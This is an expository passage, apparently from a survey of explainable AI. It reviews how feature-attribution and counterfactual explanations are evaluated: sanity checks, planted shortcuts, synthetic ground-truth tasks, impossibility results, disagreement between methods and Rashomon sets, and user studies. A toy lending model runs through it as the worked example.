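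Passing the check is not strong evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a method for explaining the lending model always swapped the contributions of income and the payment record. It would pass because its output would change whenever the coefficients changed, but its explanations would nearly always be wrong.

Failing the check is not conclusive either. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that guided backpropagation did much better than several gradient methods in a deletion test, where they blurred the regions that each map marked as important. They gave two reasons for the conflict between the two tests. First, noisy maps score well on the check, because two maps of random dots have almost nothing in common and so count as a large change. Second, scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers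 don't respond to the plain surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should give the lake no importance before or after the scrambling.

The argument about lower layers does not explain why guided backpropagation failed even when every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) suggest in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the images were partly responsible. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, even an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit, which is also what a trained network should use. They made pictures that contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and both maps looked different from the untrained network's map.

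Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. It remains an easy way to catch a method that ignores the model altogether, and researchers still use it for that. For example, *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies it from the top layer down, from the bottom layer up, and to single layers.

### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with it. Test data often contain the same shortcut, so a model that relies on it can still score well, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains. People hope explanations will expose such models before deployment. Researchers can test this by planting a shortcut themselves.

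In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand X-rays labeled by bone age, along with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one version, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty group. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they took X-rays that it assigned to other age groups, added the tag and counted how often the model switched its prediction to pre-puberty. They classed a model as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the rate was below 10% for every cue and group.

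Researchers need to check what a model has learned because models don't always learn the patterns planted in their training data. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), the training recordings paired certain sounds with a misleading background. Removing the background clearly hurt recognition for some pairs, such as birds with wind, but not for others, such as dogs with clocks. If the classifier ignores the clock, an explanation that omits the clock is correct.

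When an X-ray contained the tag, the attribution maps of the shortcut models highlighted it. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. For the hand X-rays, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But the maps of normal models also highlighted the tag, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the normal model matched the ideal map slightly better than those of the shortcut model (0.76 against 0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not conclude that the model depended on it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

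A cue is harder to detect when the user doesn't know what to look for and may examine only images without it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training images, and that often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A map of one of these misclassified images cannot highlight the patch, because the image doesn't contain it. The paper's method traces the prediction back to influential training images and highlights pixels in them, and this revealed the patch.

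Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw a dog breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. Only one group heard beforehand about possible shortcuts.

| Explanation shown | Shortcut model, participants not warned | Shortcut model, participants warned |
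|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept-based | 3 | 2 |

*Median rating; a lower rating is better here because the model is defective.*

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the defective model, but they still rated it a 3, the middle of the scale, rather than rejecting it. Participants rejected it only when they had both a warning and a concept-based explanation, which tests for a cue that somebody has already named. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. An explanation could well contain a trace of the shortcut that a statistical comparison detects but a person overlooks.

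### Synthetic tasks with a computable answer

A planted shortcut provides the right answer for one cue. In a fully synthetic task, researchers can compute the contribution of every part of the input. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, built such tasks from an earlier dataset of computer-drawn birds called FunnyBirds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and their combination determines its class. The true contribution of part j is the drop in the model's score when the researchers redraw the bird without it:

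g(j) = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The training images include birds with missing parts. This avoids a major weakness of deletion tests on real data, where removing part of an image can produce an input unlike those the model was trained on. The correct answers come from the trained model's own scores, so they remain valid even when the model misclassifies a bird.

The new framework covers three kinds of data. For images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable classes. For time series, they followed the outline of each silhouette and recorded its distance from the centre at every step, which gave up to 1,251 values. To remove a wing from the series, they deleted it from the picture and traced the outline again. For tables, they used three features that range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and trained a network to predict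 whether

0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The true contribution of a feature in the table is the change in the network's score when that feature falls by one step.

The results below are the average overlap between each method's attributions and the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match. KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and T-SHAP adapts SHAP to time series. RISE hides random parts of the input, DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input, and LORE derives its attributions from rules.

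| Method | Images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP (two versions) | – | 0.39 and 0.42 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

No method closely matched the known correct explanations on images or time series. LIME had the lowest overlap with them on images but was the best at separating relevant pixels from irrelevant ones (0.93 on a measure where chance is 0.5). It divides the image into regions first, so it easily excludes the background, but it then gives the wrong importance to the parts of the bird. KernelSHAP's result on time series may be due to the set-up, which treated every time step as an independent feature and used very few reference inputs.

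The gradient's score of 0.98 on tables is less impressive than it looks because the answer key measures the effect of a very small change to one feature, which is almost the definition of the gradient. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP score lower because they measure a different quantity, each feature's contribution relative to a reference input that may be far from the input being explained.

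The same thing would happen with the lending model. For applicant 1, an answer key based on deleting one feature at a time would be (0, 0, 0.2), which is also the attribution that scored best on infidelity for such deletions. If we scale the key and the Shapley values to each sum to 1, they overlap by only 0.25, even though the Shapley values contain no mistake.

Researchers also disagree about whether the answer key should describe the model or the data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose the model, so a feature counts as important if changing it changes the model's output. Haufe and colleagues argue that many uses of explanations require more, and propose that an important feature must be statistically associated with the value being predicted. In their simplest example, x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the value to predict and x₂ is unrelated to y. The best model adds x₁ and x₂, which gives y exactly.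 Changing x₂ alone changes the output, so x₂ is important under the first criterion but not under the second. Haufe and colleagues report that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all fail their criterion. A developer debugging the model needs to know about x₂, but a scientist looking for factors related to a disease could be misled if x₂ is marked as important.

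### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Some of these failures would remain even with better software. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that a large group of attribution methods cannot be relied on to answer some simple questions about a model.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's score minus its average score on the reference inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

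The theorem also sets conditions on the data and the model. The features must vary continuously (the proof could be extended to features with many separate values), and some reference inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviours in question near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The theorem does not apply to the lending model because its features are always 0 or 1.

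Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score, and has only the attributions to go on. Let specificity be the chance of correctly concluding that the score rises when it does, and sensitivity the chance of correctly concluding that it falls when it does, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

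A user who ignored the attributions and tossed a coin would have a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5 each, which already reaches this limit.

An example with one feature shows why. A model uses only income, and the reference applicant has no income and scores 0.1. Another applicant earns £40,000 and scores 0.7, so by completeness the attribution for income is 0.6. If the score rises in a straight line, an income of £45,000 would score 0.775. If it rises to 0.9 at £30,000 and then falls steadily, £45,000 would score 0.6. The attribution is the same in both cases, but a pay rise to £45,000 would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist for any number of features.

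This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about most real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They varied individual features by up to 10% of their range in each direction and checked whether the attributions predicted how the network's score would change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

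Evaluators can still answer these questions in other ways. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the score is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, an evaluator can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if there is a known limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose the score never changes faster than the input, and the evaluator wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the score by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs on random inputs would detect such an effect 92% of the time. For ten features together, they put the number of runs needed to detect an effect over 90% of the time at roughly 20,000, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features.

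Direct queries can also target shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for reliance on surface cues, such as a word that often occurs with one label. It collects texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and tests whether the model predicts the cue's label more often for these than for texts without the cue. This tests for reliance directly and needs no attributions, but someone or something must first propose the cue.

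### Do the results carry over to deployed models?

Success in these tests is limited evidence that a method will work on a deployed model, partly because the test cases are simple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients are likewise uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if the user knows that its slope and curvature are limited. A method may therefore do well on a synthetic task because the model is simple, but fail on a large network for which nobody can guarantee such limits.

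The rankings don't even stay the same from one synthetic task to another. The gradient was nearly perfect on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tables and poor on their images. Planted shortcuts are also probably easier to find than many natural ones, since researchers usually choose an easily visible cue and make sure the model depends on it heavily. The failures with background blur suggest that subtler cues would often go unnoticed.

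Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a method highlights a tag that the model ignores, users have good reason to doubt the method's similar highlights on a real X-ray. Haufe and colleagues similarly consider synthetic benchmarks useful for exposing faults but only a partial validation of methods that pass. However, a method that fails on one task may not fail on another, as happened with guided backpropagation.

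*Signal or noise?*, a study of models that classify electrocardiograms, illustrates how hard it is to interpret results from realistic models. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The attribution methods may be unreliable, or the networks may have learned to use different parts of the heartbeat. Researchers cannot tell which from the maps alone unless they already know what each network uses. A hospital could learn more by planting a cue in a copy of its own training data, retraining the network and checking whether the maps reveal the cue. However, this would test the maps on a different network from the one in use, and only for a cue that the hospital had thought of.

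## When sound explanations of the same decision conflict

Explanations can conflict even when all of them are correct. If the lender has to name the main reason for refusing applicant 2, who has only a clean payment record, it could name either income or savings. Which one ranks first depends on choices that the applicant never sees.

### The choice of reference input

Shapley values divide the difference between an applicant's score and the score of a reference input. The reference used for applicant 1, somebody with none of the features, can't explain why applicant 2 was refused, because it scores only 0.1, less than applicant 2's 0.3. The whole difference comes from applicant 2's clean payment record. The lender has to compare applicant 2 with somebody it would approve instead. Three possible profiles each score 0.9, which is 0.6 more than applicant 2.

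| Approved profile used as reference | Due to income (A) | Due to savings (B) | Due to record (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the first row, income and savings share the 0.6 equally, as they did for applicant 1, because either one is enough. In the second row, savings get zero because the profile and applicant 2 both lack them. The arithmetic is exact in every row, but a letter based on the second row would give income as the reason, while one based on the third would give savings.

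The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values applies only once somebody has decided what an absent feature means, so it doesn't resolve the conflict. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed that different decisions give very different results, and argued that this makes the claim of uniqueness meaningless. They proposed a version with a single reference input, as in the table, and proved a uniqueness result for it, but somebody still has to pick the reference.

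Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted this version to refused loans at the US bank Wells Fargo. A common reference is a profile with values close to the maximum, which for applicant 2 would be the first row, but they think median values are arguably more reasonable. The lender could also use the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, though for applicant 2 the other two profiles are equally near. Nair and colleagues leave the choice open because their method works with any reference.

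The choice of comparison group can often change the leading reason given for a decision. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records, trained a model on them and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed. One version used 50 picked at random, and the other used the 50 that the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. The leading reason differed between the versions for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same 50 applicants, changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

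Sudjianto and Burakov selected one case because the change was so large. The applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half of its members had ever been overdue, so the overdue account became the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had been overdue, but they used only 27% of their credit, so credit use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov built strong interactions into their simulation, and the share of affected refusals could differ for real borrowers.

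### The disagreement problem

Explanation methods can also conflict with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered it. Nearly all of them thought attribution sizes could not be compared across methods, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different kinds of number. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

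Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest compares the k most important features in each explanation:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement requires the same sign instead, and signed rank agreement requires both. Rank correlation compares how the two explanations order a set of features that the user chooses, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs from such a set that both explanations put in the same order.

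They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both worked with large regions of the image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

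Some of these numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features from each explanation on the COMPAS dataset, which has only seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

In a second study, 25 participants from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date. Another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements at work, seven used personal rules of thumb and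 five had no way to resolve them. These 12 people are the basis for the paper's figure of 86% for arbitrary heuristics or no solution. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness, although the faithfulness metrics disagree too.

Krishna and colleagues suspected that complex models are harder to approximate, so that each method goes wrong in its own way. Later work identified causes that don't involve any error. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement to how methods handle interactions between features and how they handle features that are statistically related. Income and savings interact in the lending model because the effect of one depends on the other. Even if every method uses the approved profile with all three features as its reference, the results for applicant 2 differ:

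| How the method measures a feature's effect | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the approved profile | 0 | 0 |
| Give it to applicant 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Herbinger and colleagues divide the data into regions where such methods agree. Among applicants without savings, the lending model reduces to 0.1 + 0.6·A + 0.2·C, and all three methods attribute 0.6 to income. Among applicants without a steady income, they all attribute 0.6 to savings. Applicant 2 belongs to both groups, so whether the methods agree on income or on savings depends on which group is used.

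*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This could make the explanations easier to use, but it may change the decisions. The methods would agree perfectly if the lender adopted the formula 0.1 + 0.3·A + 0.3·B + 0.2·C. An applicant with only a steady income would then score 0.4 instead of 0.7, and the lender would refuse a loan it now approves.

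### Several valid counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation doesn't need a reference input, but the same decision may have several counterfactuals. Applicant 2 has two: gaining a steady income and gaining large savings. Each changes one feature, so they tie under a rule that selects the counterfactual changing the fewest features.

More realistic models allow more possible explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists the usual criteria for a good counterfactual: a small change, few altered features and a realistic result. Algorithms that favour different criteria can give very different answers. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) finds that ten algorithms gave widely varying explanations for one person in an Australian credit dataset.

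Both counterfactuals for applicant 2 are true of the model, so they don't contradict each other. The problem arises when the lender reports only one. Someone who could build up savings but can't get a permanent job gains little from being told about income. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a model's features don't correspond neatly to real-world actions, so someone has to choose subjectively which changes to mention. A provider can exploit this freedom by choosing whichever valid explanation suits it best.

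### Several equally accurate models

The choice of model can create a conflict before anyone chooses an explanation method. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best. If F is the class of models, L(f) the average loss (error) of model f, f* the best model in the class and ε the margin, then

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the name in 2001, after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

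Suppose every past customer of the lender had either both a steady income and large savings or neither. The original formula then has the same loss on the data as an income-only formula that replaces max(A, B) with A, and a savings-only formula that replaces it with B. All three give applicant 2 a score of 0.3. When applicant 2 is compared with the approved profile that has all three features, income and savings each get an attribution of 0.3 under the original formula, income alone gets 0.6 under the income-only formula, and savings alone gets 0.6 under the savings-only formula. This time the counterfactuals contradict each other, because gaining savings would help applicant 2 under the original formula but not under the income-only one.

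In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) looked for such conflicts in 24 datasets, using four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, which is a linear model. The comparisons covered only test cases on which all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, two models' explanations ranked the features very differently (a rank correlation below 0.5). In 76.8%, at least one of the top three features differed. For COMPAS defendants whom both models rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in a tree-based model's explanation and age in the logistic regression's. On a dataset about income, sex was usually among the top three features for the logistic regression but not for the tree-based model, so an auditor looking for discrimination might flag one and not the other.

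These percentages have two caveats. The logistic regression had an average accuracy of 79.2%, against 82.7% for the best tree-based model, so a strict margin would exclude it from the Rashomon set. The study also used one version of SHAP for the tree-based models and another for the logistic regression, which may explain part of the disagreement. But tree-based models explained with the same version also disagreed with one another; their average rank correlation was 0.68.

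In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained many models to predict a car's actions in driving scenes and kept those that reached at least 95% of the best performance. They measured agreement on the ranking of all the features with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every model gives the same ranking. It averaged 0.32 for 100 tree-based models and 0.07 for 32 graph neural networks. Thirty-two random rankings would average about 0.03, so the networks' explanations had very little in common. Spieker and colleagues were reassured that the models agreed more on the few most important features, scoring 0.6 to 0.9 on another measure. However, that measure's formula also counts agreement on which features are unimportant, so models that each picked one of 42 features at random would score about 0.9.

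A stricter accuracy threshold may not make models' explanations agree much more. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares models that differ only through randomness in training, and finds that loosening the threshold hardly changes how much their explanations agree, particularly for images.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Anyone checking applicant 2's refusal needs an explanation of the particular model that made it. A scientist studying a disease has more reason to worry, because an equally good model might point to different factors.

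### Averaging, reporting the spread or fixing the question

One response is to average the conflicting explanations. Averaging over either the three approved profiles or the three formulas attributes 0.3 each to income and savings. The result depends less on any single arbitrary choice, but it can be false. If the lender actually uses the income-only formula, savings had nothing to do with the refusal. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) therefore argues that explanations should bring out the differences between models instead of converging on a value common to all of them. Averaging over methods also combines numbers that aren't comparable. Averaging over references still requires choosing which references to include. Sudjianto and Burakov averaged over 50, and using a different 50 changed the leading reason.

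Another response is to report how much the explanations vary. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model and argues for tools that let users compare explanations. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation between the explanations that several models give for the same case. The lender could report an explanation with some confidence if the score is above 0.7, but should not treat any one explanation as definitive if it is below 0.5. In a test with four models, an explanation that scored above 0.7 had an 89.2% chance of agreeing with that of a fifth model, compared with 34.1% for one below 0.5.

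A low score gives a loan officer reason not to present one model's reasons as the only ones. But the lender has to train several models to compute the score, and the result depends on which models are included. The tree-based models agreed with one another more than with the logistic regression, so leaving out the logistic regression would usually raise the score. A high score doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, because several methods or models can share a fault. For applicant 2, reporting a spread of 0 to 0.6 for both income and savings would be accurate but much less useful than saying that either one would have been enough.

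The remaining option is to specify the question before computing anything. *The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends that the person who wants the explanation choose the reference by asking why the outcome differed from some other outcome. Applicant 2 might ask why the lender approved a neighbour with a steady income, a clean record and no savings. That comparison has one correct set of Shapley values, which attributes the whole difference to income. This is the most convincing of the three responses because it removes the ambiguity that caused the conflict. Shanklin and colleagues take a similar approach when they choose how to test an explanation according to its purpose.

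But the question has to be specific enough. "What is the smallest change that would have got me the loan?" still has two answers for applicant 2, and the lender should give both. Settling on one question also leaves out information the applicant might have wanted, since the comparison with the neighbour doesn't show that savings would have worked too. An applicant who doesn't know which comparisons are possible can hardly choose between them, so the lender will often choose. US credit rules don't dictate the choice. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the official interpretations describe comparisons with applicants who only just passed as well as with all applicants.

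## Testing whether people understand an explanation

An applicant or loan officer may not understand an explanation even when it correctly answers the question the lender chose. Measures of faithfulness can't detect this because they only compare the explanation with the model. Detecting it requires studies with people, and researchers have measured quite different things and called them all understanding.

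### Satisfaction, felt understanding and tested understanding

Satisfaction is how good, helpful or trustworthy people say an explanation is. Felt understanding is how well they say they understand the model. Tested understanding is how well they do on a task that requires understanding the model, usually predicting what it will do.

A loan officer might read applicant 1's Shapley values and report high satisfaction and a good understanding of the model, but still fail a test of predicting its decisions. Asked about an applicant who has only large savings, the officer might add the 0.3 for savings to the reference score of 0.1, get 0.4 and predict a refusal. The model gives this applicant 0.7 and approves the loan.

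*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviews 97 papers with user evaluations and groups their measures into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of people and AI. Ratings are easy to collect, but it is often unclear how informative they are. For example, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a widely used questionnaire, has no psychometric validation.

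### How a simulation test works

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, people see an explanation of a model's output and then predict that output. With many methods, the explanation reveals the output. LIME's explanations can include the predicted probability, and anyone can add up applicant 1's Shapley values to get the score. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed a test that avoids this problem.

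Participants first study 16 inputs with the correct labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations. They then predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. After studying the same 16 examples with explanations, they predict the outputs for the same new inputs again. Participants never see explanations of the new inputs, so the explanations can't give away the model's outputs. The first round of predictions shows how well people do without explanations.

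Hase and Bansal also ran a counterfactual version of the test. Participants see an input, its correct label and the model's prediction, and they predict what the model will do with an altered version of that input. They do this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

The test inputs also have to be chosen carefully, because participants who know the subject can predict the outputs of a usually correct model by giving the correct answers, without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced the forward test so that the model was wrong on half the inputs and predicted each class equally often. The lending model shows why predictions need to be balanced across classes. It approves six of the eight possible combinations of features, so somebody who always answered "approve" would predict six decisions correctly, as many as somebody who added up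 Shapley values as the loan officer did. If approvals and refusals counted equally, adding up Shapley values would score 83% and always answering "approve" would score 50%.

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and analysed 2,166 of their predictions about the outputs of two models. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME and Anchors, they tested prototype explanations, which show a known example that the model treats as similar to the input, and decision boundary explanations, which show a series of edits that would change the model's prediction. A fifth condition combined all four. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The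 first two columns of results and the last two are different breakdowns of the same predictions.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy without explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
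| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's on the income records and the prototypes' on altered inputs were statistically significant. Even those two are weak evidence, since among 20 comparisons about one would probably pass the usual threshold by chance. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so some of the other methods may have helped without the study detecting it. Participants also saw the same examples again with the explanations, and no separate group repeated the test without them, so practice may account for part of any improvement.

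One test item shows that an explanation can be true and still not help. Anchors explained a positive prediction for a film review by the presence of the word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied. Because the rule only described a sufficient condition for a positive prediction, not a necessary one, participants could not tell from it that the model would now predict a negative review. Only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct after participants had seen explanations.

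Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation revealed the model's reasons. The ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A modest link is possible, but nobody could have used these ratings to identify the explanations that helped.

### Do more faithful explanations help people understand?

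Much of the work on faithfulness assumes that people will understand a model better if its explanations are more faithful. According to Baer and colleagues, Colin and colleagues had earlier tested this idea with images. Participants studied saliency maps together with the model's outputs, then predicted its output for new images from the maps alone. Methods with better faithfulness scores did not clearly lead to better predictions, and for some datasets the association was negative. However, the methods also differed in how complex their maps were, so the test did not isolate the effect of faithfulness.

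Baer and colleagues solved this problem by making the explanations themselves. Their 200 participants saw curves that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A curve belonged to class A if a certain short section contained a peak and to class B if it contained a valley. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a heatmap, to find the right section. The heatmap did not show which class the curve belonged to. For one group, it covered the right section exactly. For the other three, Baer and colleagues shifted it so that it overlapped the section by 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

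| Overlap with the right section | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower in the 70% and 55% groups than in the 100% group. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues think this suggests a threshold beyond which making an explanation worse has no further effect. But accuracy in the 70% group was already so close to chance that it could hardly fall further, and it had dropped by similar amounts over the two steps above 70% (6.6 and 8.1 points). A steady decline that stops at chance would fit the data about as well.

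Even with perfect heatmaps (full overlap), only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near 50%. Of those 23, only 12 described the rule correctly. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without grasping the rule, or may have been unable to put the rule into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, not the curve underneath.

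As overlap decreased, people's sense that they understood the AI fell much less than their tested understanding. In the group with full overlap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their predictions were barely better than guesses. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with participants' accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), but mostly hardly at all when they weren't. If that holds elsewhere, satisfaction surveys are least informative when the explanations are poor, which is when a lender would most need a warning. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell from it whether a misplaced heatmap is worse than none.

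### Predicting the model and doing the real task

People rarely have to predict a model's output as part of their job. A loan officer, for example, decides about loans with the model's output already on the screen, and may not read the explanation at all. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used photographs of food to compare predicting an AI's output with making decisions with its help. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of each plate was above a given percentage, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either with four pictures of similar plates or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

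In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation and its explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Participants who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
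| **Judging the food** | | |
| Participants who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preferences and trust ratings both reversed when the task changed. When people judged the food themselves, they preferred the ingredient lists but caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates. A company that relied on the prediction task would have found no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation, and a company that asked its users which kind they liked would have chosen the kind that left more errors uncorrected. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, though only with food and online participants.

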